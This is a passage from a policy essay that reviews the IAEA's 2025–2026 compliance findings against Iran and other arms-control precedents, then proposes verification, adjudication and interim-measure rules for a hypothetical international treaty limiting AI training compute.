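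In November 2024 the Board asked Rafael Grossi, the agency's head since 2019, for a full assessment. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) went to members on 31 May 2025. Its conclusions on the four sites were:

| Site | What the agency concluded | What it could not determine |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | In 2003 Iran used undeclared uranium metal to make neutron sources, which start a bomb's chain reaction, and ran at least two explosive tests with them | Whether the metal was used up, mixed with declared material or still outside safeguards |
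| Varamin | Iran ran an undeclared pilot plant for processing uranium ore from 1999 to 2003 | The fate of the uranium, and whether Iran built the larger plant it had planned |
| Marivan | Iran ran explosive tests in 2003, four of them with full-size implosion systems, and prepared for later tests with neutron detectors | Whether the later tests took place |
| Turquzabad | Iran stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the other sites there until 2018 | Where the contents went, and where particles enriched to as much as 18 percent came from |

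In the same report, the IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan were part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s.

The agency wrote that it had no credible indications of a continuing undeclared programme of this kind. It also did not claim that Iran had diverted declared uranium to a bomb. It acknowledged that safeguards don't prohibit enrichment to 60 percent, although it was seriously concerned that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was producing such material. The missing uranium mattered because of what Iran had apparently used it for, since the amount was of limited use in itself. The agency estimated the undeclared metal at Lavisan-Shian at about 10 kilograms of natural uranium, and its "significant quantity" for natural uranium is 10 tonnes.

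Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, thought the agency was too cautious. They say that the programme was Iran's crash effort to build nuclear weapons, that weapons work continued on a smaller scale after 2003, and that the agency should have covered about 15 other major sites. A treaty body has good reason to be this cautious, because the accused state only has to disprove one overstatement to cast doubt on its other findings.

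### How a closed question reopened

The agency's best new evidence came from a laboratory in Tehran where Iran had secretly made uranium metal between 1995 and 2000. Iran declared the work in 2003, and the agency sealed what was left, much of it waste in which uranium was hard to measure. The agency's 2015 assessment had attributed a 19.8-kilogram shortfall at this laboratory to measurement uncertainty.

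In 2022 Iran dissolved 302.7 kilograms of the waste and metal at its Isfahan conversion plant while inspectors watched. The laboratory's uranium had come almost entirely from one foreign supplier and contained a known proportion of the rare isotope uranium-236. The proportion in the tank was lower, so the laboratory's uranium must have been mixed with uranium from another source. If the proportion were a tenth lower, for example, a tenth of the uranium in the tank would have come from the other source. Iran replied that the tank had held leftovers from earlier work.

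Inspectors subtracted the added uranium to work out how much had come from the laboratory, and it was less than Iran had declared. Since the material had been under seal from 2003 until it was dissolved, the error had to be in Iran's original declaration. The shortfall was now far too large to be explained by instrument error. In 2024 Iran submitted corrected accounts for the Isfahan plant, but later withdrew them.

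Particles from Turquzabad had the same isotopic signature as the laboratory's uranium. The agency made both sets of measurements itself, so this link didn't depend on documents from a foreign intelligence service. The agency had no samples from Lavisan-Shian. It traced the uranium metal there to the laboratory mainly by comparing analyses of the metal, which it had on file, with analyses Iran had supplied after declaring the experiments in 2003. Photographs and videos gave some further support. The agency based its conclusion that Iran had made and tested neutron sources on "all safeguards-relevant information" and cited nothing more specific. Albright and colleagues say that the agency holds all of Iran's "nuclear archive", the files that Israel took from Tehran in 2018. The agency names third parties among its sources but doesn't say which conclusions would survive without them. It should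 have said so, because it was least able to check the claims most obviously connected to a bomb.

### What Iran said in its defence

Iran replied within three days. Its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) said Israel had fabricated the evidence. That claim is a fair reason to distrust the photographs, but it does little to explain the particles that inspectors collected themselves.

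Iran blamed sabotage for the particles. On 28 May it had shown the agency official papers, Western media reports and printouts of two emails, which it said proved that a hostile network had contaminated Varamin and Turquzabad. Sabotage is possible, but the saboteurs would have needed uranium with the laboratory's signature, either from Iran or from the original supplier. When inspectors asked for footage from the security cameras at Turquzabad, Iran said it had installed them only after the site became famous in September 2018. The agency said published photographs, some from Iranian media, showed the cameras there earlier. Iran denied that such photographs existed and complained that nobody had shown them to it. The agency could have settled the dispute over the cameras by attaching one of the photographs.

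The argument over demolished buildings was similar. Iran gave a reason for each demolition, including a new motorway at Lavisan-Shian and scavengers looking for scrap iron at Marivan. Each reason is plausible alone, but the demolition at Marivan began immediately after the agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. A control bunker at Marivan also disappeared after inspectors had visited. Iran said the bunker had sheltered teams disposing of old munitions. The agency didn't believe this, because teams at a large outdoor site can stand further away instead.

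Iran had a stronger case when it complained of too little notice. It said that several claims were new to it, including those about the structured programme and the uranium containers at Varamin. It also denied having received the results that matched the laboratory's uranium with the Turquzabad particles. The agency said it had shared them, but conceded in a footnote that it had done so recently and that Iran might need more time to answer. The Board voted 12 days after the report came out.

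Iran also argued that the Board had closed the whole subject in December 2015. But inspectors found the particles years later, and a state should not be able to use an old clearance against new evidence. Still, the agency made its position needlessly confusing. In 2022 and 2023 it told the Board that its questions about Lavisan-Shian and Marivan were "no longer outstanding at this stage", and in 2025 it explained that this did not mean "resolved". An accused state ought to be able to tell whether a treaty body has cleared it, suspended the case for lack of evidence, or given up asking.

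### The finding of June 2025

The Board adopted its resolution on 12 June 2025. A Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline gives the vote as 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and DW adds that two of the 35 members did not vote.

The IAEA's 2025 resolution on Iran contains three separate findings. The first is that Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time over undeclared nuclear material and activities constituted non-compliance. The second is that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The third is that the inability of Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, to give assurance that the programme was entirely peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

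The Board had to decide only whether Iran owed the agency answers about the uranium and had failed to give them, not whether Iran had tested neutron sources in 2003. That weakens Iran's complaint about notice, because inspectors had been asking the basic questions since 2019, even if the report contained new material. But a finding about cooperation is easy to misreport. A headline writer will be tempted to shorten "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to "diversion".

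The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Washington and Tehran were negotiating at the time, and the resolution supported the talks. Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board adopted the resolution. The UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by Britain, France, Germany and the United States, later explained that the Board had wanted to give Iran time "to choose a different path".

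### From the bombing to the Security Council

The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants. By the end of June the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2026). Iran suspended cooperation, but in the autumn inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities, though not to the bombed ones. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the Board passed another resolution demanding information, and Iran cancelled an agreement with the agency on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume. A new war, which began on 28 February 2026, also included strikes on nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, 2026).

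The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 and returned to the subject on 10 June 2026. The 2025 resolution "finds" Iran in non-compliance, whereas the June 2026 resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only "recalls" that finding and gives its date. Press reports also date the finding to June 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) mistakenly dates it to the June 2026 meeting and describes it as a result of Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites.

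Iran had failed to explain the uranium for six years before the bombing, but the wrong date makes its breach look like a consequence of the bombing. The Board is partly to blame for the confusion, because in June 2026 it added a new complaint to its old finding. It regretted Iran's failure to remedy its non-compliance, "including" its failure to provide access to uranium that inspectors had been unable to verify for a year. Iran has a much better excuse for the new complaint, and the Board never ruled on it separately.

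On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) says that Grossi was to send the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report. The Board's main votes on Iran compare as follows:

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | First finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
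| 4 February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Second finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Resolution recalling the second finding | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The vote totals for the two reports are similar, but Russia and China voted in favour in 2006 and, with Niger, cast the only three votes against in 2026. After the first report, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enrichment and then imposed sanctions. After the second, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, concrete action was unlikely because Russia and China can veto it.

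Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, called the resolution a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the agency's impartiality, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. The four Western governments replied that the Statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance, and that the Board had already put this off at five meetings to give Iran more time. The European Union, in a statement published by the EEAS, also described the report as a procedural step that the Statute requires.

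The Western governments have the better legal argument, because under Article XII.C the Board "shall" report. But the argument is awkward for them, because if the duty is mandatory, they had helped the Board neglect it for more than a year. The charge that the resolution was political is harder to dismiss, because one of its four sponsors had bombed the sites that inspectors could no longer enter and was still exchanging fire with Iran in the week of the vote.

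### Can a state be faulted for closing a bombed site?

Najafi told the Board that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible". This is almost the wording of *force majeure*, the doctrine in international law that excuses a state from a duty when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to perform. The excuse covers only that duty, and only for as long as performing it remains impossible.

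In the first weeks Iran had that excuse. Nobody could expect it to guide inspectors through collapsed tunnels during an air campaign, and the agency had sent its inspectors home. By November 2026 the physical danger was a weaker reason. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at that month's Board meeting the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented access. Inspectors had also visited the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr in September.

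By then Iran's main objection to inspections was the risk of another attack. In a letter that month it told the agency that talks on inspections could not proceed while the US president was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran also complained that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Even if Grossi is right that inspectors could enter the tunnels safely, Iran may be right that their findings would help someone choose targets.

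Before the strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms are still at one site, but inspectors have lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of where the material has been. Iranian officials could still report how much is left, even though the tunnels were bombed. Iran would fear that the report might reach its enemies, but it could give the agency a total first and the locations later, or let inspectors seal the tunnel entrances without going in. The agency has suggested "technical and gradual measures" like these.

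Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September 2026 that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran can fairly be faulted for making verification depend on a deal, because it already owes the International Atomic Energy Agency information under a safeguards agreement that it can't suspend on its own. It is much less at fault for keeping inspectors out of particular tunnels while attacks continue. Its refusal is also poor evidence that it has diverted the uranium, since a government that had left all of it in place would also be afraid to reveal its location.

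An AI treaty could set rules in advance for inspections after an attack. Deadlines for visits would pause until an expert acceptable to both sides judged the site safe, but the duty to report how many chips had survived would continue. A government that bombed a data centre should also not be allowed to cite the resulting loss of access as evidence against the owner.

### What states will tell inspectors next time

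Nothing in the agency's documents suggests that the finding of 12 June 2025 caused the attack of 13 June. Israel must have prepared such a large operation long before the vote. But other governments can draw a lesson from the dates without proof of a connection, and what happened at Isfahan reinforces that lesson.

Iran responded to the finding the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the agency, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Diplomats believe that the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, and said that it was "increasingly concerned". After the bombing, Iran would probably be reluctant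 to reveal the location.

Inspections have fallen sharply. There were 493 in Iran in 2024, according to Iran's 2025 reply, which cited agency figures. In the quarter before the November 2026 meeting, inspectors worked only at Bushehr. The strikes can't explain all of the lost access, because Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and had long refused to give early notice of new facilities. But before June 2025 inspectors could regularly check Iran's declared enriched uranium, and since then they have not been able to.

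Israel had earlier bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq, in 1981. Over the next decade Iraq built a secret enrichment programme that inspectors failed to notice. How far the attack caused this is disputed, since Saddam Hussein may have wanted a bomb anyway. The IAEA's General Conference later declared that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates international law and the agency's Statute. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, cited this declaration on the day Israel struck Iran.

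If governments expect attacks on declared sites, honest governments will also start to hide facilities. Hiding will then be weaker evidence of cheating, so an attack meant to stop one cheater would make later ones harder to identify. Suppose 90 percent of cheating governments and 5 percent of honest ones would leave a large data centre off the treaty's register. Finding an unregistered centre would then have a likelihood ratio of 18, and would raise the probability that the government is cheating from 1 percent to about 15 percent. If fear of attack led 30 percent of honest governments to do the same, the ratio would fall to 3, and the discovery would raise the probability to only about 3 percent.

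This problem is severe in MIRI's draft, because the United States and China would see everything the technical body learned and either could attack on "credible evidence". Keeping coordinates secret would help only a little, because satellites can find large data centres. It might, however, protect a store of spare chips.

Every January since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites under an agreement not to attack them. Nobody checks that the lists are complete. An AI treaty could add that check by protecting a data centre from attack only while it was registered and open to inspectors. An honest government would then be safer declaring a site than hiding it. People who fear superintelligence would object that this could shield a prohibited training run in a registered building, and they would be right unless inspectors there also had the power to switch off the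 chips.

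## Who makes the finding, and what may be done before it

If inspectors can switch off a country's chips, somebody must decide when they may do it and, later, whether the country broke the treaty. Older treaties have left such judgments to the other party, to a board of governments or, in Syria's case, partly to technical staff. A court or a panel of experts could also decide.

### States that judge each other

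Under the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side judged whether the other had complied. They argued in secret in joint commissions, using classified evidence, and Ifft thinks this generally worked. The commission for the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons produced more than 100 agreements and joint statements. But such a commission has no one to break the tie when the two sides disagree about a serious charge.

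The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres but allowed similar missiles on ships and aircraft. Its inspections ended in 2001. The United States told Russia in 2013 that it suspected a Russian missile violated the treaty, made its suspicions public in 2014, and named the missile, the 9M729, only in late 2017.

In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the charge. Russia had flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for tests of missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had also flown the missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test might have been legal alone, but together they meant that Russia had a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range.

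Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it put the launcher and the missile's container on display. American officials did not attend because, they said, nobody could tell the missile's range by looking at it. That was reasonable, but the United States did not publish the flight data that might have settled the question. Russia had its own complaints, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied.

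The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the US military fired a cruise missile from a ground launcher of the same family as those in Romania. The launch didn't prove that the launchers in Romania broke the treaty, but a neutral judge would have wanted to examine them.

The American charge was probably right. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had used the 9M729 against his country, and another Ukrainian official said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Yet in six years Washington had persuaded mainly its own allies. If the United States accused China over the telecoms building, each government would again judge its own case, and the only fast remedy would be leaving the treaty. Smaller members would struggle to judge for themselves. Ifft asks how a state like Bolivia could assess technical claims about Iran.

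### A board of governments

A board can outvote the accused state, unless that state or an ally has a veto. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up the joint UN-OPCW team that investigated who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia supported the team at first and agreed to extend its work in 2016. *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* (Becker-Jakob, 2019) describes how Russia began to question the team's impartiality as its role in the war grew. In November 2017, weeks after the team blamed Syria for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed a further extension. It wanted a new body, with the Security Council helping to choose the investigators and determine who was responsible, which would presumably have given Russia, Syria's main ally, a veto over the verdict.

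Politics can also distort a board's judgment when nobody has a veto. GCSP's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a report by experts including Ifft, warns that unrelated political considerations can stop such boards from acting against a guilty state. Such considerations can presumably also turn a board against an innocent state if enough members depend on the accuser for trade or protection. A board can vote in an afternoon, but it may wait years for a convenient moment, as the IAEA's Board did over Iran.

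### The technical staff

With the Security Council blocked, Britain and ten other states called a special session of the OPCW's members in June 2018. The members rejected five amendments and then voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

Technical staff don't need a political majority for each conclusion, so the accused state's allies can't vote one down. Staff may also be less partial than governments. The joint team that Russia had called biased examined eleven cases. It blamed Syrian forces for four and the Islamic State for two, and reached no conclusion in the other five, which doesn't suggest that it was determined to blame the Syrian government.

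India voted against the 2018 decision because it gave the director-general "unprecedented and unchecked powers", according to Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons*. The objection is serious, but a director-general can also have too little independence. In 2002, at Washington's urging, the OPCW's members removed its first director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but he did not get the job back. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Council can recall the Director-General without giving a reason. An AI treaty should instead require a stated reason for any recall and forbid recall while a case is open.

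Governments also controlled the OPCW team's money. The extra staff and equipment required a larger budget, which passed by 99 to 27 in November 2018, the first time the organisation's annual budget had gone to a vote. The team was still setting up in April 2019 and published its first report a year later. Even then it could not make a final finding of non-compliance. Some of the states that opposed the decision to create the team considered the process circular, because the gravest cases would go back to the Security Council, whose paralysis had prompted that decision.

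The vote also divided the OPCW's members further, and a few months later their review conference failed to agree on a final document, partly because of the new team. If an AI treaty gave its staff this power from the start, members would not have to create it during a dispute, and investigators would be ready when the first case arrived.

### A court or a panel of experts

GCSP found no arms control treaty that lets a state take a dispute to an independent judge and requires the accused state to answer and accept the judgment. It says some treaties seem designed to prevent this. The chemical weapons treaty does provide for advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice. An advisory opinion might suit a non-urgent, purely legal question, such as whether a tenant's chips count towards a data centre's total.

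In September 2013 Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship, after a protest at an oil platform. The ship flew the Dutch flag, and on 21 October the Netherlands asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to order its release. Russia refused to take part, but the tribunal went ahead. On 22 November it voted 19 to 2, with the Russian judge in the minority, to order Russia to free the ship and crew once the Netherlands had posted a bond of 3.6 million euros.

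The interim order took 32 days. A separate arbitration panel took until August 2015 to decide that Russia had acted unlawfully, and until 2017 to set damages. Russia did not accept the order, though it released the crew under an amnesty and later returned the ship. So a court can avoid deadlock and issue an interim order fairly quickly, but it can't make a powerful state obey.

For an AI treaty, it would probably be best for the technical staff to gather and test the evidence, a panel of engineers and lawyers to decide whether it shows a breach, and the council of governments to choose the response. The treaty body could appoint a standing list of panellists before any dispute and draw five by lot for each case, excluding citizens of the accused and accusing states. Daley's hypothetical agreement between the United States and China has a jointly run technical secretariat. The panel would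 have less room to improvise if, as Daley also recommends, the parties agreed in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it.

The two governments might well reject a binding panel, since no arms control treaty has one. They could still let a panel publish its opinion and require any council member who votes against that opinion to give reasons.

### Counting votes

If the council keeps the decision for itself, its voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose it has fifteen members, including the accuser and the accused.

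| Rule for a finding of breach | Votes needed | Friends the accused needs to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 15 of 15 | None |
| Consensus without the accused and the accuser | 13 of 13 | 1 |
| Simple majority | 8 of 15 | 7 |
| Two thirds of all members | 10 of 15 | 5 |
| Two thirds without the accused and the accuser | 9 of 13 | 5 |

A consensus rule protects an accused state from a finding of breach equally well whether or not it has broken the treaty. Excluding the accused and the accuser from the vote would not solve this problem for Scher and colleagues' draft in a dispute between the United States and China, because the initial Council would have no members left to vote.

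Suppose the accuser has five allies on the fifteen-member council that always vote with it, and the accused has three. The other five members judge the evidence independently, with the power test's error rates, so each votes to find a breach in 90 percent of guilty cases and 5 percent of innocent ones. Under a simple majority, the accuser needs only two of these five votes, and the council would condemn about 2 percent of innocent states and almost every guilty one. Under a two-thirds rule, the accuser needs four of the five, and the council would condemn about 1 innocent state in 33,000 but miss 8 percent of the guilty ones. The real gap between the two rules would be smaller, as with any vote on shared evidence.

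Excluding the accused and the accuser from the two-thirds vote would leave these results unchanged, since the accuser would still need four of the five. The exclusion is still worth making, because a state is more likely to accept a verdict if its accuser had no vote. But a state with five loyal friends could not be found in breach whatever it did, and no voting rule can make those friends consider the evidence. Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob (2021) argue in *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context* that the success of arms control depends more on the will of its members, above all the great powers, than on how a treaty is designed.

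Drafters should also decide how abstentions count. The OPCW's Executive Council needs the votes of two thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, and its 2020 decision on Syria passed with one vote to spare. Under the same rule, both of the IAEA Board's findings against Iran would have failed.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected one may vote. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both states sit on the Council, any nine of the other 39 members can prevent that majority by not voting to stop the inspection. Under the same rule, a fifteen-member AI council that included both states would need 12 of its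 13 eligible votes to stop an inspection.

This rule suits an inspection because a mistaken visit does little harm. It would be a bad rule for sanctions, because the support of two governments would be enough to impose them. Another weakness is that a member must be willing to request the inspection. Becker-Jakob notes that in the Syrian case, members used none of the Convention's formal procedures for suspected breaches, including challenge inspections.

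### Measures before a finding

Even a good judge may be too slow. The treaty body therefore needs interim measures, meaning temporary, reversible steps that it can take before any finding of breach. These terms would be reasonable:

| Measure | Evidence needed | When it lapses | Compensation if the state complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve records and equipment | A specific written doubt | When the case closes, or after 90 days | Treaty fund pays for storage |
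| Continuous monitoring | A doubt the host has not resolved, such as a positive power test | After 30 days, unless the panel renews it | Treaty fund pays for equipment and staff |
| Power down chips | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a breach, normally undeclared chips that inspectors have seen | After 14 days, unless the panel renews it for up to 60 more | Treaty fund pays a fixed rate per chip |

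The Director-General should be able to order all three, because a council could take days to meet. Scher and colleagues' draft contains a useful model. If delay would be a security risk, the Director-General may change the training thresholds at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. But the draft sets no deadline for reviewing a pause in a declared training run. Its technical body may pause a run that shows worrying capabilities "until it deems it safe" to continue.

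The draft also requires a state that discovers on its territory a training run above the limits to report and halt it. The state may let the run resume only with the technical body's approval. An honest government that found its telecoms tenant training a prohibited model would therefore have to stop the run without waiting for an order.

Powering down chips is fairly easy to undo, because developers regularly save the state of a training run and can usually resume it with little lost but time. The order must exempt equipment that people depend on. Continuous monitoring is harder to reverse, though it seems milder, because a rival can't forget what it has learned from a power recording. Inspectors should therefore seal the recordings, open only what the panel needs, and destroy the rest if the case fails.

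An innocent state is most likely to lose computing time at a declared data centre where a meter has raised a false alarm. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, shutting down 5,000 of them for 14 days costs about $3.4 million. A fixed rate of compensation would avoid long arguments about lost customers, though it would underpay some owners. Under the draft, the Council's members fund the budget, so at first the United States and China would pay for mistakes anywhere in the world, which might make them more careful.

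The treaty could instead require the accuser to post a bond, as the tribunal required of the Netherlands. But a bond far too small to deter a rich state with bad evidence could still deter a poor state with good evidence.

### Conclusions between "compliant" and "in breach"

A panel that can only convict or acquit will overstate what it knows in many cases. It could instead choose among five conclusions:

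- no evidence of a breach, with a description of what inspectors searched and what they could have missed;
- unresolved, with a list of the evidence that would settle the question;
- a correctable failure, such as an unregistered building or wrong figures;
- unjustified refusal to cooperate;
- breach of a central limit, such as the training cap.

The panel should reach a separate conclusion on each charge. If inspectors found 5,000 of a tenant's chips in the telecoms building but couldn't tell what they had been doing, the failure to register them would be correctable and the alleged training run would be unresolved. GCSP cautions that even small failures break a legal duty, and that repeated ones can amount to a material breach. The panel should therefore be able to move a state that repeatedly fails to register buildings into a more serious category.

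GCSP also says that there is no objective measure of intent and that judging it invites abuse. The panel could avoid most of this problem by grading the conduct and discussing intent only where it has direct evidence, such as an order to hide the chips.

"Unresolved" is the most useful of these conclusions but also the most dangerous, because it can leave a state under lasting suspicion. Scotland's "not proven" verdict in criminal trials, which the Scottish Parliament voted to abolish in 2025, did this to some of the defendants it acquitted. A treaty body can't always avoid such a verdict, because the evidence may be inconclusive. But it can let the charge lapse after a set period, perhaps 90 days, unless new evidence arrives. It should also forbid members to penalize a state over an unresolved charge.

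### Abusive accusations

An accusation can be wrong without being abusive. After one positive power test, the telecoms building was only 15 percent likely to be illegal, so about 85 percent of reasonable inspection requests made at that level of suspicion would find nothing. If the treaty punished states for all of these, they would soon make very few requests.

The treaty should punish dishonesty and recklessness in making requests. Abuse would include forging evidence, hiding known doubts about a source, and repeating a failed request without new evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council reviews each challenge inspection afterwards. If it finds that the requesting state abused its right to request one, it considers whether that state should pay some of the cost. Articles X and XI of Scher and colleagues' draft set no penalty for a baseless request.

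A fine alone would do little to deter a superpower from making abusive inspection requests, since it might willingly pay a few million dollars to look inside a rival's data centre. A better penalty would be to suspend its right to request inspections on its own for a year. It could still report a suspicion during that year, but two other members would have to support its request. Suspending the right altogether could leave a real violation unexamined if the state that noticed it was one that had lied before. The panel should decide whether a request was abusive, since a council might protect a powerful accuser for the same reasons it might protect a powerful violator.

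### Withdrawing a finding

The US government has never formally withdrawn its discredited accusation about yellow rain. A treaty should make it easier to admit such a mistake.

The International Court of Justice can revise a judgment if someone discovers a decisive fact that neither the Court nor the party asking for revision knew at the time. That party must apply within six months of the discovery and within ten years of the judgment. An AI treaty could adopt this test and extend it to cases where a source is later found to be a fraud or an instrument faulty. The technical staff should also be able to apply, because they may be the first to discover their own error.

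If withdrawing a finding took ten of fifteen votes, the accuser and five allies could keep a false finding in force indefinitely. Once the panel has accepted that the new evidence is serious, the old finding should therefore lapse unless the council confirms it by the majority required for a new finding. Sanctions would end when the finding lapsed. The treaty body should also send the correction to every government and organisation that received the original finding, and pay any compensation due.

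### Does this give a cheater time?

The obvious objection to all these safeguards is that a guilty state will use every one of them to keep its chips running. Suppose the telecoms building holds 30,000 H100s and its operators want to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap. At 40 percent of the chips' top speed, that takes about 96 days. The case might go like this:

| Date | Event | Share of the run completed |
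|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The secret run begins | 0% |
| 2 March | It passes the cap of 10^24 FLOP | 1% |
| 11 March | A state reports a positive power test and requests an inspection; the host must preserve records | 10% |
| 12 March | The council's time to stop the inspection runs out | 11% |
| 13 March | The host's first answer is due; inspectors enter and find the chips | 12% |
| 14 March | The operators power down the chips on the Director-General's order | 13% |
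| 27 March | The panel renews the order | 13% |
| 8 April | The host's full answer is due | 13% |
| 15 April | The panel sends the host a draft finding | 13% |
| 29 April | The host's comments on the draft are due | 13% |
| 6 May | The panel finds a breach | 13% |

The careful part of the procedure takes almost eight weeks, but the chips are off for nearly all of it. If they had stayed on until the finding, the run would have been 68 percent complete by then. The safeguards before the shutdown let the run continue for three days, or about 3 percent of its length, while ten days passed before anyone raised the alarm. Better detection would therefore do more to stop cheaters early than taking away the host's right to answer.

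A state that skipped the procedure and bombed the building on 11 March would have saved those three days, but with only one positive test as evidence, it would more likely than not have hit a legal building.

The objection is stronger if the operators need only 10^24 FLOP, perhaps because their algorithms have improved. They would then finish on 2 March, nine days before the first report, so no procedure would be fast enough to stop them. Inspectors could still find the chips and establish that the host had failed to declare them, but the operators might have copied the model elsewhere.

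It is strongest if the host keeps the inspectors out on 13 March. The treaty body then has no way to switch off the chips, and the run advances by about 7 percent a week. The panel could still give the host 48 hours to justify the refusal or offer another form of access. If the host did neither, the panel could find on 15 March that it had refused to cooperate without justification. Other members could stop selling the country chips that day, but they could not stop the run, and the accuser might then decide to take Protective Actions on its own.
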